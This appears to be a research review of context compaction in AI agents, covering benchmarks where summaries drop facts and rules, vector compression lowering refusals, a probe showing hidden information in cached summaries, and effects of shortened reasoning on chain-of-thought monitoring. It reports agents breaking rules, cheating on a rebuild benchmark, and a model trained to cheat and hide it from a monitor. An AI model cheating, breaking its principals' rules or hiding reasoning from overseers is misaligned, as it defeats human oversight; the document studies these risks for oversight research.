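When given a summary, the agent completed an average of 56.7% of the tasks across the twelve models that wrote summaries. The results ranged from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with those by Claude Opus 5. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the twelve models where the agent had a summary.

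| Task | What the agent had | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Search | No history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Coding | Summary and edited files | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Coding | Edited files only | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding | Original files only | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |

Compressing the context late in a run hurt search agents more than coding agents, because a search agent's progress exists only in its context, while a coding agent saves its progress in files. In one coding task, though, the agent had found the function it needed but hadn't yet used it in an edit. Four of the twelve summaries left the function out, and every run that continued from those four failed. Finding the function again took four of the eight remaining actions.

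The 56.7% probably overstates the damage. More than 90% of the failed runs ran out of actions, and the researchers didn't test the agent with its full history under the same limit. Some of those runs might have failed without compression too, since a new attempt can easily take a few more actions than the original. The compression was also severe. At the earliest cut, the coding histories averaged only 2,300 tokens, which left about 230 for the summary, whereas Pi by default compresses only when a 200,000-token window is almost full.

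Chen, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only at 10%, so the results don't show how much accuracy would improve with longer summaries. A separate test of length suggests that models fall short when asked to keep more text. Three models asked to keep 80% of a history kept a median of 51% to 76%. For the longest histories, the median was only 12–14%, whether the target was 20% or 80%.

### Open questions recorded as settled

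To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information in each history that the agent needed to continue, about 28 items on average. The model then checked each summary against the list. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6% (about one and a half per summary).

Summaries left out something important in nearly half of the failed runs. These runs repeated completed work more often than other failed runs, by 18.2 percentage points. Summaries presented an unresolved idea as settled about as often, in 56.7% of the runs that failed with actions remaining and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often an agent succeeds despite the same errors.

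One search task was to identify a school with a Latin name that had formed in the 1990s from a girls' school and a boys' school, in a town whose history goes back to the second half of the 19th century. Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which had formed from a girls' school and a boys' school in 1991. However, "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and the town is older than the one in the question. With its full history, the agent kept searching and eventually found the correct answer, Veritas College in South Africa. GLM 5.3 Flash's summary listed Emmanuel under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong answer two actions later. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and in one of those cases the agent had found a web page that reproduced the question.

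A summary can also make the opposite error and leave open an option the agent had already decided against. In another search, the agent had found an article that matched a rare clue but had eight authors instead of seven, so it decided to look elsewhere. All twelve summaries recorded the eight authors. Four treated the article as rejected or only noted the mismatch, and the agent succeeded with all of them. The other eight left open whether the article might still be the right one, and with five of these the agent used up all 39 remaining actions. A check that only counts preserved facts would score these summaries about the same.

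Compaction can also help an agent that is stuck. In the longest search, the history contained about 700,000 characters and no promising candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary singled out two search results that the agent had never followed up. The agent then confirmed the answer in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

### Recent events lose influence

An agent also needs to know where it is in a task. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps by writing code. The agent can look up most lost facts again, which helps to separate the effects of missing information from other effects of compaction. MiniMax-M3 did the tasks and wrote the summaries. As in Pi, each new summary incorporated the previous one.

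Summaries did no better than truncation (dropping the oldest messages) with context budgets of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They were clearly better only at the smallest budget, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with truncation.

The researchers then compared the agent's choices at the same point in a task under different contexts. They first tested the last decision of a run, when the agent should declare the task finished. They rebuilt the context as a summary, a truncated history and the full history, and sampled ten next actions from each. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 77.2% with the truncated history and 66.6% with the full history. With the summary, it more often kept working on a task it had already finished.

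A second test measured how much the newest events affect later decisions. It compared the full history with three shorter contexts: the previous summary plus the new events word for word, an updated summary that includes the new events, and the previous summary without them. The researchers sampled 24 next actions from each context at every decision until the next compaction. If p(a) is the share of samples in which the agent chose action a with the full history, and q(a) is the share with a shorter context, the distance between them is

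D = ½ × Σₐ |p(a) − q(a)|

The distance D is 0 when the agent makes the same choices equally often and 1 when the choices don't overlap at all. After a correction for random variation, D was 0.149 with the new events word for word, 0.233 with the updated summary and 0.289 without the events. By this measure, the summary kept about 40% of the events' influence: (0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149).

The effect also appeared when the agent carried out its actions. Min and colleagues restored the app to its state at each of 590 compactions and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with the context from either before or after the compaction. With the compacted context, the agent's first action was 10.8 percentage points more likely to cause an error, and the agent repeated earlier calls more often.

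They used these errors and repetitions to improve the summary prompt without training a model. For each of twelve compactions, the model wrote three summaries, and a program picked the two that led to the fewest and the most additional errors and repeated calls. A language model compared the summaries in each pair and rewrote the prompt. With a context of 4,096 tokens, the new prompt raised the share of tasks solved from 71.4% to 77.1%. With the full history, the share was 85.7%.

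These experiments used one benchmark and much smaller contexts than most deployed agents have. They also don't show whether the summaries omitted recent events, distorted them, or included them in a form that the agent failed to use. Keeping the latest messages word for word, as Pi and CliffCompaction do, should reduce the problem until those messages are compacted.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

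Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, describe three failures from real runs:

- An agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. It had finished the first file when the summary recorded the task as removing the function everywhere. The agent did so and broke the code.
- A search agent had three candidate names and had partly verified "Tom", the correct one. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom.
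- Another search agent had identified an 18-inch-tall performer as Tom Thumb. The summary named Jeffrey Hudson instead, and the agent searched for the wrong person.

About 90% of the failures in their experiments were omissions. Omissions are hard to notice because, once the summary replaces the history, the agent acts on the summary and its actions look consistent with it.

Slipstream therefore writes the summary in the background, as CoMem does, but lets the agent keep its full history until the summary is ready. The agent takes two to four more steps on average in that time. A judge model then checks whether the summary supports the same plan and contains the facts those steps used. In the first example, the agent would next have left the second file alone and started testing, which conflicts with the instruction to remove the function everywhere. If the judge rejects a summary, a model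 repairs the specific error before the agent uses the summary.

Writing summaries in the background with a judge raised the share of tasks solved by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on BrowseComp, with Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B as agents. It also cut running time by 11–40%. Background summaries without the judge achieved most of the reduction in running time but didn't improve accuracy.

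The judge rejected 5.4–8.5% of the coding summaries. Even so, this may be enough to explain the gain, because the agents compacted often, at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. If a run compacts five times and the judge rejects 7% of summaries, about 30% of runs would contain at least one repair.

The check can catch only errors that affect the next few steps, so it will miss the loss of a detail that the agent first needs fifty steps later. On BrowseComp, 97% of compaction errors first affected the agent's behaviour in the next step. On SWE-bench Verified, 60% did so in the next step and 88% within three.

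### Lost instructions

This kind of check is also likely to miss a lost rule, because an agent may go many steps without doing anything the rule concerns. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested for lost rules with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. Early in a session, the agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then does a long stretch of unrelated work, a model compacts the history, and a user asks for something the rule forbids. A program checks whether the agent's tool call breaks the rule.

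Chen ran nine such tasks three times with each of seven models. With the full history, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When the rule was never in the context, they broke it in 47% of runs.

In a sample of 81 compacted runs, agents broke none of the rules that survived in the summary and 40% of those that didn't. Three judge models voted on whether each summary still contained the rule. At least for GLM-5.1, the violations were caused by the missing rule rather than the length of the session. The model obeyed the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, broke it in 60% of runs with a summary that lacked it, and obeyed it again when Chen put it back into that summary.

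Chen also had three models continue from one another's summaries. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs for each combination.

| Summary by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Chen attributes the failures to the summariser rather than the agent. The summariser does matter more, as the average violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarisers and from 29% to 55% across agents. But the agent also makes some difference, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of runs with one agent and 33% with another.

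After compaction, agents broke 50% of rules specific to one organisation, such as spending limits or a requirement to write in English. They broke only 6% of general safety rules, such as not disclosing personal data, because models often refuse requests that would break these rules even when the rules are not present. A safety test that covers only general rules would therefore miss most of these violations.

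When Chen cut the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Rules remained fully effective when they were in a system message that the harness preserved, but not when they were in user messages, memory entries or tool results.

Longer and more realistic tasks show a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues tracked three rules in ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program and must not copy it, use the internet or wrap the original. On average, 0.92 rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6's summaries and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex's. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules didn't cause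 them to begin.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from its files, but the other two kinds usually exist only in the conversation.

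The simplest remedy is to exempt rules from compaction. In ConstraintRot, repeating the rule word for word after each compaction reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. This didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the uncompressed history. A searchable log is a weaker safeguard, because an agent that has lost a rule has no reason to search for it.

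Repeating a rule works only if the harness can identify it. This is easy for a policy document but harder for a remark such as "leave the login page for now" in the middle of a long session. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes extracting each instruction into a record of what it concerns, where it applies, whether it permits or forbids something, and which passage it came from. A program could then detect when a summary reverses a rule or applies it too broadly. But the program can't protect an instruction that the extraction step misses, and the paper tests the approach only in a small study.

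### Risks for models trained to compress

Most of these experiments used models that were prompted to write summaries, without training specific to the test. CompAct-Bench includes at least one model that learned to compact during training, GLM 5.2, whose developers used CompactionRL. Models that continued from its summaries completed 52.0% of tasks, below the average of 56.7%. In searches cut at 75%, the success rate was 7.4% both with its summaries and with no history. However, CompactionRL trains a model to continue from its own summaries, whereas GLM 5.2 was writing for other models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, and under a strict length limit. These results suggest that such training may not carry over when other models read the summaries, but they don't show much about how well GLM 5.2 uses its own.

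Any method that limits what the model carries forward can lose information the model needs. LightThinker's gist tokens, for example, lost a number needed later in the problem. Summaries in InftyThink and MEMENTO could also record a tentative result as proven, and the model could no longer see the reasoning that contained the doubt. MEMENTO's retained cache entries might preserve some of the doubt that the words leave out, but its experiments measure accuracy and don't test for this. SelfCompact's experiments show that repeated summaries can turn right answers into wrong ones in mathematics, though the experiments used a model with no special training.

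The weaker influence of recent events may be easier to correct through training. Min and colleagues left their agent's weights unchanged, whereas RECAP trains an agent to act after compaction as it would with its full history. Delethink avoids part of the problem because it always keeps the latest reasoning word for word. The AppWorld experiments didn't include either method.

Losing instructions is less of a concern when a model solves a single problem, because restart methods and MEMENTO keep the original question in the context. It matters more for agents that receive new instructions as they work. Reinforcement learning may not prevent this loss, because a summary that drops a rule doesn't lower the agent's reward if the final test doesn't check whether the rule was followed. Dropping the rule could even raise the reward if breaking it makes the task easier. The results for CompactionRL,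 RECAP and SuffiCE are task scores, which don't measure how many instructions are kept.

Compression into vectors can also change a model's behaviour even when it preserves the content. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) used encoders that turn a user's whole request into vectors, which the model reads instead of the words. The table shows how often four models refused harmful requests.

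| Model | Encoder | Refused, original text (%) | Refused, compressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5 | 9.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.2 | 36.5 |

Nguyen and Lin attribute the drop in refusals to the encoders' training, which rewards preserving a text's meaning but not the features that trigger a refusal. In two of the models, compression largely removed a pattern of internal activity that normally accompanies refusals. Adjusting the compressed vectors brought refusals back to near their original level, so the models had not lost the ability to refuse.

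Gist-token methods such as LightThinker differ from this setup because they compress only the model's reasoning, so a harmful request would still reach the model as text. The model is more likely to miss a reason to refuse that first appears in the compressed part, as when a plan becomes dangerous only after several steps. Nguyen and Lin's experiments don't cover that case, and they used small, older models.

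## What a human reader can see of the carried state

Researchers found many compression errors by comparing a summary with the history it replaced. A person supervising an agent may want to make the same comparison to learn what the agent is relying on or whether it plans something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning works far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. Compression complicates this monitoring because later reasoning may depend on material a person can't read.

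The designs differ in whether a person can read the carried state, whether the readable part includes everything the model carries forward, and whether that part is an accurate record of the earlier reasoning.

A favourable answer to one question doesn't settle the others. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two case studies. The first, on security vulnerabilities, found internal signals that influenced a model's output, but a monitor that also had the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. In the second, prompts hinted that an authority favoured a particular answer. The monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

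The table orders the main designs from easiest to hardest to inspect.

| Carried state | Can a person read it? | Does the text include everything? | Can a person check it against the earlier reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log with a summary: GrepMem | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everything in the log |
| Restart from text: InftyThink+ | Yes | Yes | Only if the harness saves the discarded reasoning |
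| Text with retained cache: MEMENTO | The words, but not the cache entries | No | The words only, if the harness saves the trace |
| Gist tokens: LightThinker | No | There is no text | Not by reading |
| Encrypted item: OpenAI | Not outside OpenAI | Unknown | Not outside OpenAI |

After a restart, the model receives only text and any files or tools it can still use, so restarts are the easiest form of lossy compression to inspect. The words could still mean more to the model than to a person. Training seems to have fitted InftyThink+'s summaries to the model that reads them. They are far from a secret code, but a person may not understand them as the model does.

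### The recomputed-cache test

MEMENTO keeps each summary's cache entries, which the model computed while it could still attend to the full block of reasoning. Kontonis and colleagues first considered restarts, which would not have required modifying vLLM. But they suspected that the retained entries held information missing from the summaries' text, and they tested this by running the same Qwen3-8B MEMENTO model in two ways.

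In the normal mode, the software deletes the finished block and keeps the summary's cache entries. In the test mode, the model still writes the summary with the block visible, but the software then discards the cache and prefills the question and all the summaries so far. The summary's words stay the same, but its new entries depend only on the question and the earlier summaries.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%, a loss of between four and five problems out of 30. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the summaries work as "compressed pointers into cached reasoning state" and that their text alone can't simply replace the reasoning.

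The higher score comes from 64 attempts per problem in the normal mode, and the lower one from eight per problem in the test mode. Eight attempts at 30 problems give 240 answers, so the standard error is at most about 3.2 percentage points for the lower score, and 1.1 for the higher one. The difference of 15.3 points is more than four times the combined error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

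It is harder to say what the model was missing. MEMENTO's second training stage always used retained entries, so the model had not learned to work with recomputed ones and might have used them badly even if the words contained everything it needed. The effect could also build up, because each later block starts from different entries and leads to a different summary.

The test therefore measures how much this model depends on its retained entries, not how much a model trained to restart would lose. Results from models trained to restart suggest that the loss can be much smaller. Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the loss for Accordion-Thinking, and keeping the cache had no measurable effect on accuracy in Penaloza and colleagues' software tasks. A direct comparison would repeat MEMENTO's second stage with recomputed entries, using the same model and traces, but Kontonis and colleagues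 did not train such a version.

### The passcode probe

In a second experiment, Kontonis and colleagues tested whether the retained entries held specific information. They inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a real reasoning trace from AIME 2025, ran the trace through the model with masking on, and saved the keys and values of the summaries. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the five digits from the saved keys and values.

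The summaries came from the original trace, so their words had no connection with the passcode. The researchers used 15,000 examples for each model. No passcode appeared in both training and testing, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising passcodes. Random guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

The table shows the percentage of digits the probe recovered from the summary of the block with the passcode and from the next summary. The model wrote the next summary when it could no longer attend to that block.

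| Model and summary | From the fourth layer | From the last layer | From both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, block's own summary | 51.6 | 64.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, next summary | 10.8 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, block's own summary | 53.8 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, next summary | 12.8 | 22.4 | 23.0 |

As a control, the researchers also probed the summary that came before the passcode, which can't contain any information about the digits. The probe did no better than chance.

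The passcode digits reach the next summary indirectly. The first summary's entries take in information from the block, and later tokens attend to those entries. Each step needs a layer of attention, which helps explain why there is a trace of the passcode in the last layer of the next summary but almost none in the fourth.

The probe recovers about a quarter of the digits from the next summary in Qwen3-8B. If the errors on the five digits were independent, it would get the whole passcode right about 0.1% of the time from that summary, and about 12% of the time from the block's own summary. The higher figure matters more for later reasoning because MEMENTO keeps every summary in the cache. The model can attend directly to the block's own summary until it finishes, so it doesn't depend on the weaker copy in the next one.

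Kontonis and colleagues repeated the test with a toy model of four layers and 810,000 parameters. Its training sequences had ten blocks, each with five random digits and a running sum. The probe recovered 26.2% of the digits from the summary one block after the masked block, 21.4% from the summary two blocks after, and about 13% from the summary seven blocks after. During training, the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%, while the average share of digits recovered stayed between 17% and 19%. The researchers therefore attribute the leak to the architecture and not to anything the model learned.

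That conclusion fits how attention works, since any summary written with the block in view will take in some of the block. Other training might still make more use of the channel. In their post, the researchers write that they don't know how far this could go, especially with reinforcement learning.

The probe means that a detail missing from the summaries a person reads may still be in the model's memory. A password in a deleted block, for example, could leave traces in the cache even if no summary mentions it. Anyone who needs the model to forget something should recompute the cache or restart, as the earlier experiments with outdated records also suggest.

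The probe doesn't show that the model uses or conceals such details. The researchers put the digits there themselves, and a network needed thousands of labelled examples to find them. The channel isn't unique to MEMENTO. In an ordinary unbroken trace, each token's cache entries also contain more than the token's meaning, but the source of that information remains in the context.

A harness can also save the whole MEMENTO trace as text before the software deletes the blocks from the cache. A reader of that trace would find the passcode immediately. So the hidden channel is mainly a problem for people or monitoring programs that rely on the summaries to save time.

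Gist tokens have no accompanying words. LightThinker writes its reasoning as text before compressing it, so a harness could save that text. A reader would then know what the model had written, but not which parts the gist tokens preserved. They would notice a lost number, like the one in the LightThinker example, only when a later step went wrong. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in LightThinker++, where a person can compare each summary with the full step it summarises.

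### OpenAI's compaction item

OpenAI's compaction service compresses a conversation into an encrypted item that customers can't read. According to the API reference, *Compact conversation*, the output consists of all the user's messages followed by one such item. In its guide, OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers pass it back unchanged with the next request.

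Users of an early version of Codex, the company's coding agent, had to start compaction themselves, and the model then wrote an ordinary summary, OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (January 2026) explains. Codex now calls the compaction service automatically. The post says the service's encrypted content "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation".

Encrypted content is not necessarily stored as hidden states like those of gist tokens, though this wording could suggest that it is. Encryption controls who can read the content, so if the item contains a written summary, anyone with the key can read it as easily as one of Pi's. Someone with full access to a gist token's cache entries would still find only numbers. A provider could also encrypt hidden states.

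OpenAI's documentation doesn't make clear which form the item takes, though some details suggest text. The guide calls the item "the summary" and refers to settings that apply while the model produces it. In the API reference's example, the compaction pass takes 139 input tokens and generates 438, of which 64 are reasoning. These counts are consistent with a written summary, but a model generating special tokens could also produce them. The example is also too short to be typical, since its output is longer than the conversation it compacts.

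OpenAI can presumably read the item, or at least process it, because the model can't continue without its contents. The January post confirms that the server can decrypt reasoning from earlier turns, which OpenAI also returns to customers in encrypted form. The company could therefore monitor the carried state even though its customers can't.

The user's messages stay readable, so the user's instructions don't depend on whether the model included them in a summary. Rules that the agent found in a file, its own decisions and the results of its tools lack this protection. If one of them is lost, the customer can't discover this by comparing the encrypted item with the history, and a program like Min and Chen's can't check each entry against its source. The developer can still log messages, tool calls and results. They can also write their own summaries, as Pi does, but then they give up whatever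 the encrypted item preserves better.

### Do summaries report the reasoning accurately?

A readable summary is useful for oversight only if it is true, and many summaries aren't meant to report the model's reasoning. Pi removes the reasoning before it asks for a summary, so the summary is better evidence of what the agent did than of why. The judge in MEMENTO's data pipeline rewarded summaries that put findings first and left out wrong intermediate steps, and it deducted a point for describing the process. MEMENTO's prompts do ask for important rejected attempts, but a person who reads only these summaries will see tidier reasoning than the model produced.

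Min and Chen ran the most detailed test of whether a model's summaries match its history. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted each of 90 AppWorld tasks three times and wrote its own summaries with OpenClaw's prompt. Another model, Jev, then judged whether each of 26,881 summary entries had a source in the app's outputs or in the previous summary.

| Part of the summary | Entries | No source found (%) |
|---|---|---|
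| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4 |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1 |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0 |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7 |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1 |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9 |

To-do items and pending requests make up 15% of the entries but about 61% of those without a source. A reader can therefore trust a file name or account number in such a summary much more than a statement about what remains to be done.

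These percentages overstate how often the summaries are wrong. Min and Chen didn't count the task instructions or the agent's earlier reasoning as sources, so an entry that accurately repeats either can count as unsupported. Jev also tended to mark supported entries as unsupported, so Min and Chen treat their figures as upper limits. The test measures whether observations of the outside world confirmed an entry, which matters for the agent's next action, but an overseer wants to know more than that.

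The unsupported entries also change from one summary to the next. Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the following summary, and 5.3% were still there three summaries later. The model added about four new ones per summary. A plan may therefore disappear between two summaries because the model described the same situation differently, even if the agent never reconsidered the plan.

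*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that a summary restates the agent's position in another voice, which can change what seems settled or how cautious the agent should be. Some harnesses attach a notice to address this. Claude Code tells the model that the summary may be out of date, that it "was written without seeing" the most recent messages, and where to find the full transcript. Pi says only that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation. Min and Chen describe the Hermes harness, whose notice tells the agent to treat the summary as background and not as instructions. These notices can make a misreading less likely, but they can't show the agent or a person which entries are wrong.

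There is less evidence about models trained to summarise. The judge that graded *CompactionRL*'s summaries rated their faithfulness and their usefulness in continuing the task. The trained model averaged 3.52, between 3 ("usable with clear defects") and 4 ("high quality"). The judge looked for omitted requirements, failures and next steps, and emphasised what the agent needed to continue, so it could give a high score to a summary that left out the reasons for a decision. MEMENTO's judge graded only the summaries in the training data, so its scores don't show how accurately the trained models describe their own blocks.

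Even an accurate summary of a model's reasoning will mislead its reader if the written steps didn't lead to the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school mathematics, where a program can verify the steps. Correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, even though no monitor was present and the models had no incentive to hide anything.

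*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an experiment in which monitors used summaries or full traces to predict whether answers were correct. How much these helped varied considerably with the strength of the monitor and whether it could see the original prompt. An auditor who receives summaries without the original tasks may therefore miss much of the information in them.

### Training for shorter reasoning

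A model can also save tokens by reasoning more briefly from the start, but this may make its reasoning less useful to a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that a penalty on length might cause a model to skip important steps, and OpenAI later found that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured the effect in GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the model for 200 steps with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. GPT-5.6 Luna then rated each trace from 0 to 4 on two scales. Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output, and legibility is whether a person could understand it without help. The monitorability score combines the two:

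monitorability = √(coverage × legibility)

A trace with a coverage of 2 and a legibility of 4 scores 2.8, so clear writing can't fully make up for missing steps.

The researchers next tried to restore what the model had lost, without telling it what a monitor would look for. They sampled several traces z for each question x, each followed by an output o, and gave each trace the reward

r = (1 / |o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log (average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all sampled traces)]

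Here |o| is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high when an output is more likely after its own reasoning trace than after the other traces for the same question. Suppose there are two traces, and a one-token answer has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.3 after the other. The average is 0.6, so the reward is log (0.9 / 0.6), or about 0.41. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer's probability, the reward would be zero.

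The training focuses on the least informative traces. It also limits how much the model can change the output that follows from a given trace, which discourages the model from giving familiar words a private meaning.

The table shows the average scores. The last two columns are for the model after 200 steps of shortening and the further training, with the looser of the two limits the researchers tried.

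| Benchmark | Original model | After 100 steps of shortening | After 200 steps | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The decline was modest, ranging from 2% of the original score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, to 8% on GPQA Diamond. Recovery was strongest on GPQA Diamond, whose questions resemble those in the training set, and weakest on mathematics, where three-quarters of the loss remained.

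Anwar and colleagues also measured how many traces contained at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. On GPQA Diamond, this share fell from 41.9% to 37.4% after shortening and returned to 41.9% after the further training. The average trace had 71 sentences at first, 24 after shortening and 35 at the end. The changes in share are consistent with the judge's scores but add little independent support, because with 198 questions the uncertainty in the shares is larger than the changes.

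Some of the recovery in this experiment could come from writing more. The researchers trained a comparison model with a reward for every token of reasoning, and it was competitive at restoring monitorability after shortening. In a different test, length was not enough. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B to cheat on programming problems and hide it from a monitor, which caught 1.4% of the cheating. After they trained the model with the new reward, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating that remained, compared with 3.9% for a model trained to write traces of about the same length.

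These results don't show that summarising makes a model harder to monitor. A model that learns to reason briefly may never write down some steps, so no log can preserve them. A model that summarises writes its reasoning in full first, and a harness can save that text even if the model can no longer attend to it. Monitoring then depends on whether the developer keeps the text and anyone reads it.

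Some training methods, such as InftyThink+ with its optional reward for using fewer rounds, encourage the model to reason less overall as well as to summarise well. The InftyThink+ paper measures accuracy and speed, but not monitorability. A saved trace from such a model would include everything the model wrote, but it could lack the same kinds of steps as a trace from a model trained with a length penalty.
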